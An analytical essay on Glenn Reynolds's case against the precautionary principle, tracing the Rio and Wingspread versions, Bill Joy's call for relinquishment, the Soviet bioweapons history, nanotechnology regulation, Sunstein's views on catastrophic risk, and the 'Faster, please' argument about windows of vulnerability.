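# Glenn Reynolds's case for faster technology and against the precautionary principle

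## Who Glenn Reynolds is and what the precautionary principle says

Glenn Harlan Reynolds is an American law professor and blogger who has argued since 2000 that banning or slowing a dangerous technology usually makes the world less safe, because it holds back the technology's protective uses along with the harmful ones. He opposes the precautionary principle, a family of rules under which a possible serious harm justifies restraint before anyone has proved that the harm will occur.

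Reynolds teaches at the University of Tennessee College of Law. In 2001 he started Instapundit, a blog on politics, law and technology that drew 220,000 visits a day at its height during the Iraq war. Christopher Lydon (2003), in *Instajournalism*, reported that Reynolds ran it as an unpaid hobby and thought "techno-libertarian" described him better than "conservative". His other work fits that label. His own biography on PJ Media's *Glenn Reynolds* page says his chief interest is "the intersection between advanced technologies and individual liberty". He came to nanotechnology with a background in space law, and according to Cato Unbound's *Glenn Reynolds* he has chaired the National Space Society and sat on a White House advisory panel on space policy. His best-known book, *An Army of Davids* (2006), celebrates what Publishers Weekly's *An Army of Davids* review calls "the power of the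 little guy", which Reynolds thinks cheap technology has greatly increased. His most recent, *Seductive AI* (2026), is a 48-page pamphlet with a more worried tone.

He also sat on the board of the Foresight Institute, a Californian nonprofit that the engineer Eric Drexler started in the late 1980s to prepare society for nanotechnology. The institute's news page still called him a "Foresight director" when he interviewed the inventor Ray Kurzweil about a new book (Foresight Institute's *Reynolds interviews Kurzweil*). So Reynolds knew nanotechnology well when he began to write about its regulation, and he wrote as an officer of an organisation that supported it.

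### A weak version and a strong one

Max More, a philosopher who opposes the precautionary principle, traces it in *Perils, Part 2* (2010) to the German *Vorsorgeprinzip*. By his account, it then passed through the North Sea conferences of the 1980s and 1990s into European and United Nations treaties. Its wording varied along the way, and two versions show most of that variation.

The weaker version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), which 178 states adopted, by a later United Nations count. It says that where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for postponing "cost-effective measures". The principle therefore covers only grave or permanent damage, and only measures that are worth their cost.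 It rules out just this one reason for delay, so governments may still postpone measures for other reasons.

The stronger version dates from January 1998, when 32 scientists, lawyers, treaty negotiators and activists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. The Science and Environmental Health Network, which convened the meeting, published the text in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). It applies to any activity that "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", even if the harm is not serious or irreversible. People should then take precautionary measures even if science has not fully established cause and effect, and the proponent of the activity carries the burden of proof. The process must be open and democratic, and whoever decides must look at all the alternatives, "including no action", but the statement has no clause about cost.

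Suppose a company invents a coating for hospital bed rails that contains tiny metal particles that kill bacteria. Early trials suggest that wards with the coating have fewer infections, but the particles also wash off into the drains. In one laboratory study they harmed water fleas, though only at concentrations far higher than any measured in rivers so far, and nobody knows whether they build up over the years.

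An official who follows Rio first asks whether the possible damage is serious or irreversible. If the particles break down within a week, it is neither, and Principle 15 does not apply. If they might persist and accumulate, the principle does apply, and the official cannot set the water-flea study aside just because the science is unsettled. The benefits of any measure must still outweigh its drawbacks. A filter on hospital drains or a few years of river monitoring would probably meet that test, but a ban probably would not, because it would give up the reduction in infections.

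An official who follows Wingspread would treat the single study as enough to establish a threat of harm and would take some precaution at once. The company, rather than the people downstream, would bear the burden of proof on whether the particles are safe. The official must consider keeping the coating off the market but doesn't have to ban it, since a "precautionary measure" could be a label or a trial in two hospitals. The official also doesn't have to count the infections that the coating would prevent, unless the review of alternatives includes them.

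Wording alone does not determine how strict the principle is in practice. More reports that a Brazilian judge relied on the mild Rio version in 1998 to stop transgenic crops throughout the country. He also quotes a version by Søren Holm and John Harris, published in *Nature* in 1999, that keeps Rio's threshold but requires measures that prevent the harm, even where the causal link is weak and the harm unlikely. Reynolds has described the principle more starkly than any of these texts. In *Wait a Nano-Second…* (2000), he and Dave Kopel of the Independence Institute, a free-market think tank, called it a rule to "never try anything new" without certainty that it is absolutely safe.

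### The burden of proof and the opposite default

When the evidence is inconclusive, the side with the burden of proof loses. Evidence about a new technology is nearly always inconclusive, so it matters a great deal which side has the burden.

The Wingspread participants deliberately shifted the burden of proof. They complained that risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis give new products the benefit of the doubt, and that after the damage, victims have the difficult task of proving which product caused it. SEHN's *Precautionary Principle FAQs* therefore places the burden on an activity's proponents instead of "victims or potential victims". The network says those responsible for an activity must vouch for its harmlessness and answer for any damage.

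Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration does not assign the burden of proof. It lowers the amount of proof a government needs before it acts. The government must still identify a grave threat and choose a measure that justifies its cost, so whoever wants a restriction must still make the initial case for it. The closest the declaration comes to placing a duty on innovators is Principle 17, which calls for an environmental impact assessment of activities likely to do significant harm. Studying a project's effects beforehand is a much weaker requirement than proving the project safe.

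Critics of precaution would reverse the Wingspread rule. Adam Thierer, a policy scholar long at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, popularised the term "permissionless innovation" for the view that people may try out new technologies and business models by default, and that the state should step in only when someone has made a compelling case that serious harm will follow. Thierer (2013), in *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle*, developed the idea for the internet. He prefers to address valid worries about child safety, privacy or network security through learning, experiment and resilience, because precautionary rules prevent the trials from which people would learn. He argues that anyone who still wants a rule should define the problem, consider the legal and economic constraints, look for less restrictive remedies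 and then check what the rule actually achieved. A 2021 post about the right to earn a living on the Technology Liberation Front, a blog to which Thierer contributes, also places the burden of proof on the critics who would deny that freedom.

More's alternative is the "proactionary principle", a list of rules for weighing risks that he first drew up in 2004. The first rule is the freedom to innovate. Others, quoted in Econlib (2007), include "triage", which means dealing with known and proven threats before hypothetical ones, and "symmetrical treatment", which means giving a risk from technology no more weight than an equal risk from nature and counting the technology's benefits in full. Both of these rules favour the company in the hospital coating case, because infections on the ward are a proven natural threat and the river damage is hypothetical. But More also gives irreversible or persistent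 side effects priority over passing ones, so evidence that the particles accumulate would count against the coating under his principle too.

More's list rests on a claim about which mistakes people notice. If the US Food and Drug Administration approves a drug that maims people, the victims are visible, and lawyers, reporters and politicians soon find the official responsible. If it delays a drug that would have saved lives, few people learn what they lost. More quotes a former commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, who could not find one case in the agency's history of a congressional committee investigating a failure to approve a drug, while hearings about approvals were too many to count. The example shows that regulators have a motive to be too careful, but finding out how often they are too careful would require a count of the delayed drugs.

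### Bill Joy and the call for relinquishment

Reynolds came to these arguments about chemicals, crops and drugs through molecular nanotechnology, which hardly existed at the time. It is the proposed building of objects from the bottom up, one atom or molecule at a time. Ordinary manufacturing works from the top down, by casting, sawing or machining a lump of material into the wanted shape. In *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy*, Reynolds (2003) uses living things to explain the difference. No one could carve a tree out of raw matter, yet cells build trees all the time, because they contain molecular machines that work side by side in enormous numbers. Reynolds treats this as an "existence proof" that the approach can work.

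Genetic engineers already reprogram such machines, but they can use only the materials and mechanisms that life tolerates. Reynolds compares this to making clothes by training spiders and silkworms to weave in patterns, and nanotechnology to using a power loom. Its central device is the "assembler", a programmable machine about the size of a bacterium that would repeatedly pick up single atoms and press them together until they bonded. Assemblers could in principle handle substances toxic to living cells. Reynolds adds that they would not need to be able to reproduce themselves. By then, researchers had pushed individual xenon atoms into the shape of the IBM logo, but no one had built an assembler.

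Self-reproduction frightened Bill Joy. He was a cofounder and the chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, had designed microprocessors and the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system, and was no Luddite. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay in the April issue of *Wired*, Joy (2000) dates his unease to a conversation in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998, when Kurzweil told him that humans would become robots or fuse with them. Kurzweil's forthcoming book quoted a passage about people who come to depend on machines so completely that they cannot switch them off. Joy found some merit in the passage, which made him uncomfortable because Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, had written it.

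In the essay, Joy contrasts genetics, nanotechnology and robotics with the weapons of the twentieth century. A nuclear bomb required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes tended to need large facilities. The new technologies would require none of these, so small groups or individuals could do with knowledge alone what had once taken a state. Their products could also copy themselves, which a bomb cannot do. In the extreme case for nanotechnology, known as "gray goo", replicating assemblers escape through malice or a laboratory accident and consume the living world. Because companies were developing all three technologies for profit, Joy saw no clear line between civilian and military work that a government could police.

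Joy thought the breakthrough to assemblers would likely come within 20 years and an intelligent robot was possible by 2030. He relied on other people's estimates of the danger. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk of human extinction at 30 percent or more, and Kurzweil, who called himself an optimist, gave humanity a better than even chance of surviving. Joy did not examine how either figure was reached, but his argument depends only on the weaker claim that extinction is a real possibility.

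Joy considered alternatives to stopping development. Drexler had suggested an active shield of defensive nanotechnology, a sort of immune system for the biosphere. Joy replied that it might attack the biosphere itself, and that for all three technologies a shield would either come too late or be as dangerous as the thing it guarded against. He also objected that settling other planets would leave most people behind. He saw relinquishment as the "only realistic alternative", and defined it as limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

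Joy's model was the renunciation of biological weapons. The United States had given up its programme unilaterally, reasoning that such weapons are hard to invent and easy to copy, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 followed. Joy admitted that compliance would be much harder to check for commercial technologies. Checking it would require inspections on an unprecedented scale, both online and in laboratories. Scientists and engineers would also have to take an oath and have the courage to report colleagues. People would lose some privacy and freedom of action, and he expected them to resist.

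More counts Joy among the precautionary thinkers and notes that he goes further than most of them. Under the Wingspread rule, a company can sell a product once it has proved the product safe. Joy's proposal has no obvious equivalent, because he thinks the hazard begins with the knowledge, and a researcher could not show the knowledge to be safe without first acquiring it.

Reynolds replied within about three months, on the website IntellectualCapital.com. Only a few sentences of the reply survive in Foresight Institute's *Dangers of Nanotech "Relinquishment"*. Joy feared too much technology, but Reynolds wrote that "perhaps the problem is that we have too little". He argued that dangerous uses may have the advantage while nanotechnology is young, but that a mature technology will probably be able to contain them. Joy's limits might hold back the constructive uses and so end up "lengthening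 the window of vulnerability", the period when the danger has arrived but the defence has not. Reynolds later shortened the thought to "Faster, please". He still supported some government regulation. According to UPI's *Nano research should study consequences* (2002), a 2002 study of his called for modest government regulation and open professional conduct. In a December 2001 article quoted in Foresight Institute's *Finding a rational approach to nanotech opportunities and dangers*, he listed "reasonable regulations to foster responsibility and safety" among the best defences against abuse.

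## 2000 to 2003: the case against banning nanotechnology

Joy had cited the renunciation of biological weapons as proof that nations can give up a dangerous technology. In July 2000, three months after his essay appeared, Reynolds and Kopel replied in *National Review Online* that the same history was evidence against his claim.

Reynolds and Kopel took their account of the Biological Weapons Convention from *The Biology of Doom*, Ed Regis's book on the British and American germ-warfare programmes. Before the 1972 treaty, they wrote, the United States and the Soviet Union kept roughly level with each other and gave the work a low priority. After it, the Soviets could expect the Americans to comply, so more research could win them a decisive advantage, when previously it would have kept them level at best. They therefore had more reason to pursue the weapons than before. They set up an organisation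 called Biopreparat, enlarged their stocks of anthrax and tularemia, and bred smallpox for use as a weapon. Reynolds and Kopel added that quite a few smaller countries, most of them signatories, also stepped up their efforts, but did not name any.

They expected a ban on nanotechnology to have the same effect. Law-abiding countries would lose cancer cures, cheap space travel and longer youth. Terrorists and outlaw states would have more reason than before to pursue the technology, and could do so in small, cheap laboratories that inspectors would struggle to find. The argument holds only if the treaty caused the Soviet expansion, rather than merely failing to prevent it.

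The article's conclusion fits awkwardly with the rest. Nobody used the weapons, which Regis credits to political and cultural restraint, and Reynolds and Kopel conclude that "character and culture" matter more than technology. But treaties are one way countries build such restraint, so the convention may have done some good even while the Soviets were breaking it.

### The Soviet programme and the missing inspectors

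The dates do not quite fit the story. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in November 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972. Milton Leitenberg (2014) dates the Soviet Central Committee's approval of a "massive expansion" to the end of 1971, some months before the signing, in his testimony to the US House of Representatives, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. The treaty could still have contributed to the expansion, because Moscow had dropped its opposition to a ban during 1971 and could see one coming.

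The motives behind the Soviet programme are a bigger problem for Reynolds and Kopel. Raymond Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*, traces the programme back to about 1928 and places the decision to renew it between 1969 and 1971. Genetic engineering was new, Soviet biology lagged behind the West, and Soviet scientists "played the military card" to bring the new techniques into the country. Zilinskas also considers the foreign threats the leadership perceived and how it made decisions about weapons. Scientists who wanted to modernise their field would have pressed for a programme with or without a treaty.

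Soviet leaders may have believed that the American biological weapons programme had never ended. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's 2012 history, describes this belief, which American agencies had encouraged by sending false messages through a double agent. Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former officials and scientists that the messages did not affect the decision. But if Soviet leaders did believe this, they were trying to keep up with a rival they thought was cheating, so the prospect of a monopoly cannot have been what attracted them. The two historians say they could not determine the motive, and the official archives remain closed.

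The Soviet programme clearly expanded after 1972. According to Leitenberg, it had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities and could have begun making thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order. "Low priority" may understate the earlier programme, since both powers had advanced capabilities by the late 1960s, according to Tucker and Mahan (2009) in *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program*. But the Soviet Union never gained the decisive advantage over America, as Leitenberg found that its delivery systems could not reach the continental United States apart from Alaska.

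A defender of arms control would say that the convention failed because nobody could check compliance. The British draft had provided for on-site verification, but the American and Soviet negotiators took it out. Joy had asked for verification on an unprecedented scale, so the Soviet case does not test the kind of agreement he wanted, though it does suggest how hard such an agreement is to get. Russia dragged out talks on access to its military laboratories from 1993 until they collapsed in 1996. The United States refused to support a verification proposal in 2001, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes discussions since then as largely stagnant. In February 2026, according to CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026), delegates were still debating text on compliance and verification. The nuclear and chemical treaties have stronger enforcement, as the Carnegie Endowment points out,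 so the prospects for an agreement like Joy's depend heavily on whether nanotechnology would be as easy to hide as biology.

The negotiators also cut a ban on research from the British draft, so the convention did not include the kind of limit on the pursuit of knowledge that Joy wanted. Later events give his worry some support, because the treaty could not undo what American scientists had already learned and published. Leitenberg notes that virtually every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed one already visible in the American programme before 1969, and that the Pentagon had carelessly published technical details of its bomblets.

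### A demand for absolute safety

Reynolds and Kopel define the precautionary principle as a demand for certainty of absolute safety, which is much stricter than the Rio text, but they did not invent the strict version. Cass Sunstein, then a law professor at the University of Chicago, collected several formulations close to it in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). The United Nations' World Charter for Nature of 1982 held that activities should not proceed when people do not fully understand their potential adverse effects. A European conference on the seas declared that if the worst case is serious enough, "even a small amount of doubt" about safety should stop an activity. In 2002 the president of Friends of the Earth told a US Senate subcommittee that the principle forbids a risky activity until scientific evidence shows that the damage "will not occur".

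The criticism applies to the strict version of the precautionary principle, but not to the weaker version that governments had most widely endorsed. No inventor can prove absolute safety, so a rule that required it would stop nearly everything. Under the weaker version, governments should not wait for proof before taking cheap measures against grave harm. Sunstein considers this close to a truism, though a useful one. He cites a poll in which nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps on global warming "until we are sure" it is a problem. The biological weapons argument does not depend on the strict version, because it concerns what a ban would lead other people to do.

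### Three ways to govern nanotechnology

Reynolds made a fuller case on his own in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* in 2003, reworking a paper he had written for the Pacific Research Institute. He compares prohibition, military control, and a combination of modest regulation and open civilian research. He sets aside a fourth option, leaving the field to general safety law, as politically unlikely whatever its merits.

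Under military control, the government would draw researchers into classified work and make private research cumbersome. Reynolds sees why this might appeal to planners, because steam navigation, repeating firearms and high explosives gave the Western powers near-total supremacy in the nineteenth century. His example of what would go wrong is the Atomic Energy Act, under which some information was "born classified", or secret from the moment anyone thought of it. In 1953 a physicist who had left the atomic programme did weapons calculations in his own laboratory, then wrote to the Atomic Energy Commission asking for an approved safe to keep them in. He had no clearance, so creating the information had been illegal, and the commission believed it could not clear him.

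Reynolds argues that secrecy would also make the technology less safe, because civilian researchers work in the open, where more people can find faults. If nanotechnology led to a cure for cancer or old age, Pentagon officials would control who received it. He concedes that military control is less risky than prohibition, since a country surprised by an enemy's secret programme would at least have one of its own.

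### Four obstacles to a ban

Reynolds begins his case against prohibition with Drexler, who at first kept quiet about nanotechnology because he feared where it might lead. Drexler changed his mind when he realised that other people could have the same idea, and he later learned that the physicist Richard Feynman had anticipated it decades earlier. Since the idea is now widely known, a ban would have to cover research and development, and Reynolds thinks it would face four "insuperable" problems.

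A ban on assemblers alone would leave nearly all the research leading up to them legal, and only the last stage would go underground. A ban broad enough to cover that earlier research would also cover high-precision chip making and much of biotechnology.

Reynolds argues that a ban would be hard to enforce because nanotechnology research is easy to conceal. Enrichment plants can give away a nuclear programme, and unusual ingredients can give away a chemical one. Nanotechnology researchers used computers and two kinds of microscope that can image and move single atoms, and the microscopes were cheap enough for laboratories to build. Reynolds expects telltale equipment to appear eventually, but too late for a ban to work.

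A ban would create bureaucracy, because officials would demand advance approval for any project close to the banned research. This would slow honest researchers and do little to catch those who never applied.

Reynolds thinks the most serious obstacle is that a ban would have to be perfect. Stopping all nanotechnology research would prevent all the harm from it, but a ban that stopped 99.999% of it and left a few projects running in rogue states would probably allow just as much harm and bring no benefits. It might be worse than no ban, because the rogue states would have a monopoly and everyone else would lack the means to build countermeasures.

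Reynolds offers the percentage as an illustration and does not derive it. If there were 100,000 projects around the world, a ban that stopped 99.999% of them would leave one. To do as much harm as an unrestricted field, that project would have to get as far alone as it would have with 99,999 others publishing results, training students and selling equipment. The Soviet weapons scientists relied heavily on American work even with an empire's resources. A lone programme would probably be slower, and the delay might be worth having if others used the time to prepare. Reynolds would have to reply that a ban also stops the preparation, which is the stronger half of his argument.

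Reynolds does not expect other controls to be perfect. Later in the article, he accepts that criminals would get round licences for work with the riskiest devices by theft, bribery and blackmail, as they do with explosives. He still thinks licences "might offer some benefits", and he says export controls have been modestly effective in some fields. Unlike a ban, a licensing system that some people evade still lets responsible researchers work. His argument that a ban would have to be perfect therefore applies to a general prohibition, and is much weaker against a restriction on one dangerous device or experiment.

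### When rules defeat themselves

To show that regulators can do damage too, Reynolds borrows three "paradoxes of the regulatory state" from a 1990 article by Sunstein.

The first is that overregulation produces underregulation. If a law demands very strict controls regardless of cost, officials avoid issuing or enforcing them. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration had to be so strict with each workplace toxin it regulated that it had controlled only ten of the many it could have. A nanotechnology law that required absolute safety could likewise leave most products unregulated.

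Strict rules for new risks can also raise the total risk. When the government requires new cars to be much cleaner, they cost more, and people keep driving their dirty old ones for longer. This paradox applies to nanotechnology only where a safer new product would replace a worse old one, as a precise cancer treatment might replace a crude one. It applies less to self-replicating machines, which would not replace anything.

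The third paradox concerns rules that make companies use the best available technology. A company that invents a better filter may have to install it at its own expense, so it has a reason not to invent one.

Each example shows a problem with a particular kind of rule, which a better rule could fix. Reynolds roughly agrees when he advises regulators to move in small steps. But he also makes the stronger claim that regulation leads to "Frankensteinian results far more often than does science". He cites a petrol additive that polluted groundwater and an airbag rule that may have led to deaths, but two cases are not enough to establish how often regulation or science causes harm.

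### The rules Reynolds accepts

Reynolds's preferred model comes from genetic engineering. In the early 1970s the biochemist Paul Berg planned an experiment with a tumour virus and the gut bacterium *E. coli*, but postponed it after colleagues feared that it might create an infectious cancer. In 1974 he and other scientists published a letter calling for a moratorium on experiments that might produce deadly bacteria or viruses, and researchers generally observed it. They met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to write detailed guidelines, which the National Institutes of Health turned into rules for the research it funded. The agency loosened the rules as experience accumulated, and many companies followed them voluntarily.

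Reynolds calls the regulation of recombinant DNA research the most successful example of technology control in the twentieth century. He praises it as "soft law", which works through professional habit and turns every colleague into a potential regulator. The moratorium on that research fits his argument because it was narrow and brief, and the scientists who proposed it understood the work. He allows that a pause on "some specific aspects" of nanotechnology might one day be appropriate, but he objects to long, general ones. In an undated column for Fox News, he points to experiments at Cold Spring Harbor in 1977, which showed that bacteria could not fully read the DNA of higher animals. He argues that a lasting moratorium would have prevented the research that showed the fears to be exaggerated, as well as the development of improved insulin and the tools that identified HIV.

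Asilomar has two problems as a model. First, Reynolds says both that the rules largely prevented misuse and that the original fears were overblown. If the danger was never real, the absence of disasters is little evidence of how soft law would cope with a real one. Second, in his own earlier example, the Soviet Union was using the same new techniques to design weapons while Western biologists were following the guidelines, and no professional norm stopped it. Asilomar dealt with accidents, but Reynolds wrote in 2003 that the real problem with nanotechnology is abuse rather than accident.

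Reynolds's detailed proposals are stricter than his slogans. He thinks a government that bans research to suppress knowledge probably violates the First Amendment, but that it can certainly regulate research for safety. He proposes that laboratories physically contain self-replicating devices, and that designers make the devices depend on an ingredient that does not exist in nature, so that an escaped one could not multiply. He also suggests built-in protections such as encrypted instructions that turn to nonsense if they mutate, a cap on the number of generations, and a record of every change to the software.

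Many of these ideas also appear in the Foresight Guidelines, which grew out of a 1999 workshop held by the Foresight Institute, where Reynolds sat on the board. Under the guidelines, artificial replicators must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment. The guidelines also discourage designs that can evolve, call for devices to be traceable, and would restrict the means of molecular manufacturing, where possible, to people who accept the guidelines. Insurers could offer discounts to organisations that comply. Nobody had built a replicator when the workshop met, so these are precautions against an unproven harm. They would easily satisfy the Rio principle, because the harm would be grave and the measures fairly cheap.

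### Sunstein on paralysis and catastrophe

Sunstein's work on precaution partly supports Reynolds's case. In 2003 Sunstein interpreted the strong version of the precautionary principle as requiring regulation of any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even when the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He called it "literally paralyzing", because it forbids regulation as well as innovation. Permitting nanotechnology risks runaway replicators, but banning it risks the deaths of patients it would have cured, and perhaps a rogue state with a monopoly, so the principle rules out both. Sunstein thinks people miss this partly because they feel losses more strongly than missed gains, and partly because they think of nature as kind.

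This undercuts the assumption that stopping is always the safe choice, but it doesn't show that speed is safe. Sunstein wants officials to look at all the risks together, and a person who counts only the risks of delay leaves out the risks of going ahead. Even in this article he holds that a one in 100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves "extremely serious attention".

Sunstein later took up the harder case, where the worst outcome is a catastrophe and nobody knows how likely it is. One possible rule is "maximin", choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates it with a choice between two gambles with unknown odds. The first either pays $100 or gets you shot, and the second either pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. Under maximin, you choose the second. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) judged the rule a terrible idea for regulation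 in general, since it would probably make people worse off. But he found it attractive under certain conditions, for instance when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable.

In another essay, *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), Sunstein proposes that officials who cannot estimate the odds ask how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and what people would give up to avoid it. He warns that eliminating the worst cases from artificial intelligence would sacrifice extraordinary gains. He also observes that earlier writers' examples for maximin, genetically modified crops and nuclear power, now look "badly out of date". Still, he concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable against a catastrophe of unknown probability when it would be imprudent to wait and learn, and he accepts that this may mean taking too many precautions.

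Those two questions separate the measures Reynolds rejected from the ones he accepted. A ban on nanotechnology would have given up all the benefits he hoped for, while a rule that replicators must not survive outdoors would have given up very little. The perfection argument even has the form of maximin. Reynolds compares the worst outcome under a ban, a rogue state that nobody can resist, with the worst outcome without one, a rogue state facing opponents who have the same technology, and he prefers the second. The comparison supports his position only if open research produces a working defence in time. His 2003 article offers little evidence that it would, beyond a remark that the advances that let ordinary laboratories synthesise viruses will probably also make such threats easier to counter.

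## From 2005: An Army of Davids and "Faster, please"

In 2003 Reynolds gave little reason to think that open research would produce defences in time. His book *An Army of Davids* (2006) offers a reason. It argues that cheap technology moves power from large institutions to individuals, which lets far more people work on a problem.

Reynolds records music in his basement and brews his own beer. The Week repeats his point that thirty or forty years earlier, both took scarce money and specialised knowledge. In *Capitalism and More*, Reynolds (2006) used Marx's terms to argue that workers will probably control the means of production, because capitalism has made many tools cheap enough for anyone to buy. At the time this applied mostly to music, journalism and video, but he expected manufacturing to follow. The book's conclusion, which Jason Clarke's *Book review* (2006) quotes, welcomes a world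 "a bit more like the eighteenth century than the twentieth".

A hostile review, the Washington Examiner's *Army of One*, called this a "techno-anarchist utopia". Reynolds's own position is milder. In a description of the book in the P2P Foundation's *Army of Davids*, he says the internet has not made nation-states obsolete, because its users still live in places where governments can coerce them. He points out that the file-sharing service Napster is gone.

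### A pack, not a herd

Cheap tools help bad people as well as good ones. The programmer John Walker, reviewing the book in Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2006), calls individual empowerment "morally neutral" for this reason. He shares Reynolds's optimism, though, because good people far outnumber bad ones. If a society encourages good people to be "a pack, not a herd" (the title of the book's fifth chapter), they can act as an immune system against the few who misuse their new powers. Walker thinks this would work far better than top-down repression or relinquishment.

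United Flight 93, the last plane hijacked on 11 September 2001, shows how a pack can work. Airlines had long taught crews to cooperate with hijackers, who usually wanted money or a flight somewhere else. The passengers learned by telephone that other hijackers had flown planes into the World Trade Center. Little more than an hour after the first plane hit, and without new instructions, they worked out that the old advice was wrong and fought back. The plane crashed in a Pennsylvania field, short of its target.

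This is decentralized adaptation, in which people cope with a new danger or technology through many separate trials and corrections. One person's bad guess hurts relatively few people and others can copy a good one, whereas a central rule applies the same guess to everybody. This kind of adaptation depends on news travelling quickly. *Speed Saves* (Welch, 2003) credited Reynolds with arguing persuasively that systems that produce knowledge faster save lives.

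Reynolds extends the idea to nanotechnology in the book's ninth chapter. He accepts that individuals and small groups will one day have powers that only states once had, and that some will misuse them. In passages quoted in Foresight Institute's *New Reynolds' book covers nanotech & power*, he still argues that a world full of nanotechnology would be less threatening than one where it is "a closely held government monopoly", because it would be rich, which helps to discourage bad behaviour, and no single group or government would have overwhelming power. The point about power is persuasive when the threat is a tyrannical government, since its citizens could resist, but less so when it is a single person with a replicator, because spreading the technology also creates more such people.

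### The singularity and the review of Kurzweil

The book's twelfth chapter takes up the singularity. Reynolds had already defined it in *Here It Comes* (2005), his Wall Street Journal review of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, as the point at which technology has changed society so much that predictions made today will be very inaccurate. That definition fits an argument for decentralized adaptation, because people who adjust as they go only have to notice what is happening and don't need the forecasts that a regulator writing rules years ahead has to rely on.

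Kurzweil described the mechanism in a September 2005 interview with Reynolds for Instapundit. In the extract on the blog Isegoria, he predicted that machines would match the full range of human intelligence within 25 years. He said they would then be able to redesign themselves, faster with each cycle, until people without enhancements could no longer follow. He based this partly on progress in brain scanning. He said its resolution was roughly doubling every year, and he expected effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s. In the excerpts published by the Foresight Institute, he predicted that by 2030, $1,000 worth of computing would be about a thousand times as powerful as a human brain.

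Econlib (2005) said Kurzweil had answered its doubts about his forecasts only in general terms. A reader there added that scientists did not even know the mechanisms of many important classes of drug. The reader was right to doubt the brain models, which nobody has completed. AI has still advanced enormously, mainly because engineers trained large networks on human text and other data. Kurzweil's forecast of powerful AI has held up much better than his account of how people would build it, and this matters for anyone choosing in advance which technologies to hurry.

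In the review, Reynolds reports Kurzweil's view that the best cure for dangerous technology is more technology, since abandoning research would drive it underground. Kurzweil also wanted precautions like the Asilomar guidelines, and much more research into antiviral drugs, rapid vaccines, defensive nanotechnology and AI designed to stay friendly. Reynolds found this persuasive but doubted that anyone would listen in time.

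Reynolds doubted that government could move fast enough to handle the dangers Kurzweil described. He recalled a congressional hearing in the 1980s on whether America should build its own version of Minitel, France's state-funded text network. That time slowness did no harm, because the internet made Minitel obsolete before Congress could pay for a copy. But he asked what would happen when a government that adapts slowly to a new disease falls behind a threat that grows exponentially. "Perhaps it won't matter," he answered, because private entrepreneurs seemed to have beaten back computer viruses faster than any agency could, and vaccine makers could earn billions.

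This passage raises a problem for the case for speed, because if institutions adapt at their own pace, faster technology leaves them further behind. Reynolds hopes that companies will fill the gap, but computer viruses are an easy case, because each customer who buys protection gets most of the benefit. A vaccine also protects people who did not pay for it, and a vaccine against a disease that does not exist yet may have no customers. Reynolds seems to have recognised this, as he wanted public money for some defences.

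### Where "Faster, please" comes from

Other writers have also used the phrase "Faster, please." Michael Ledeen, a foreign-policy writer, used it in the early 2000s to urge the overthrow of the Iranian government, and later as the name of his PJ Media blog. James Pethokoukis, an economics writer at the American Enterprise Institute, has used it as the title of a newsletter about growth and technology. On Instapundit, Reynolds often attaches it to a link about a medical or technical advance. In *Embrace the machine that works better than magic*, a newspaper column from about 2006 or 2007, he treated it as a common saying: "As they say, faster please."

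That column calls for faster progress on better batteries, rapid responses to disease, nanotechnology and safer nuclear power. Reynolds wanted scientists to be able to make a working vaccine within 30 days of encountering a new infection, and he suggested that federal research money might help with batteries. "Faster" here mostly expresses impatience for good things, and the column does not claim that speed makes anyone safer except in the passage on disease.

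Reynolds made that claim in *Popular Mechanics* in about November 2009. The Foresight Institute posted a note on his article just after reporting on the first Executive Program at Singularity University, a Californian teaching venture. That programme began in early November, according to a participant's blog, *Sigularity University Executive Program* (2009).

Chris Peterson quotes the argument in *Reynolds advocates faster nano/AI R&D for safety reasons*. Reynolds writes that "Destructive technologies generally seem to come along sooner than constructive ones". War rockets came before missile interceptors, and biological warfare before antibiotics. From this pattern he infers, as he had in his reply to Joy, that there will be a window of vulnerability. He argues that "the slower we move, the longer that window may remain open", which gives "the evil, the unscrupulous or the careless" more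 time to do harm. He concludes, "Faster, please." Peterson called the argument counterintuitive but thought it might be right.

The two examples support the first step better than the last one, because some dangers go without an adequate defense for a very long time however fast engineers work. Interceptors did follow rockets, but after decades of work no country can reliably stop a large nuclear missile attack. Deterrence, treaties and luck have done more to prevent one. Antibiotics work against anthrax but not against smallpox.

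### How much speed could help

The argument depends on how long a window of vulnerability lasts and how likely disaster is in each year of it. Nobody has measured either number, but suppose for illustration that the window lasts ten years and each year brings a 2% chance of disaster. The chance of getting through one year is 98%, so the chance of getting through all ten is 0.98^10, or about 82%, which leaves about an 18% chance of disaster.

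In the most favourable version of Reynolds's argument, everyone works twice as fast, the defence arrives after five years, and the yearly risk stays the same. The chance of disaster then falls to about 10%.

The yearly risk might rise, though. If research moves twice as fast, dangerous inventions also arrive twice as fast, and people have less time to test each one. If the yearly risk rises to 4%, the chance of disaster over five years is back to about 18%.

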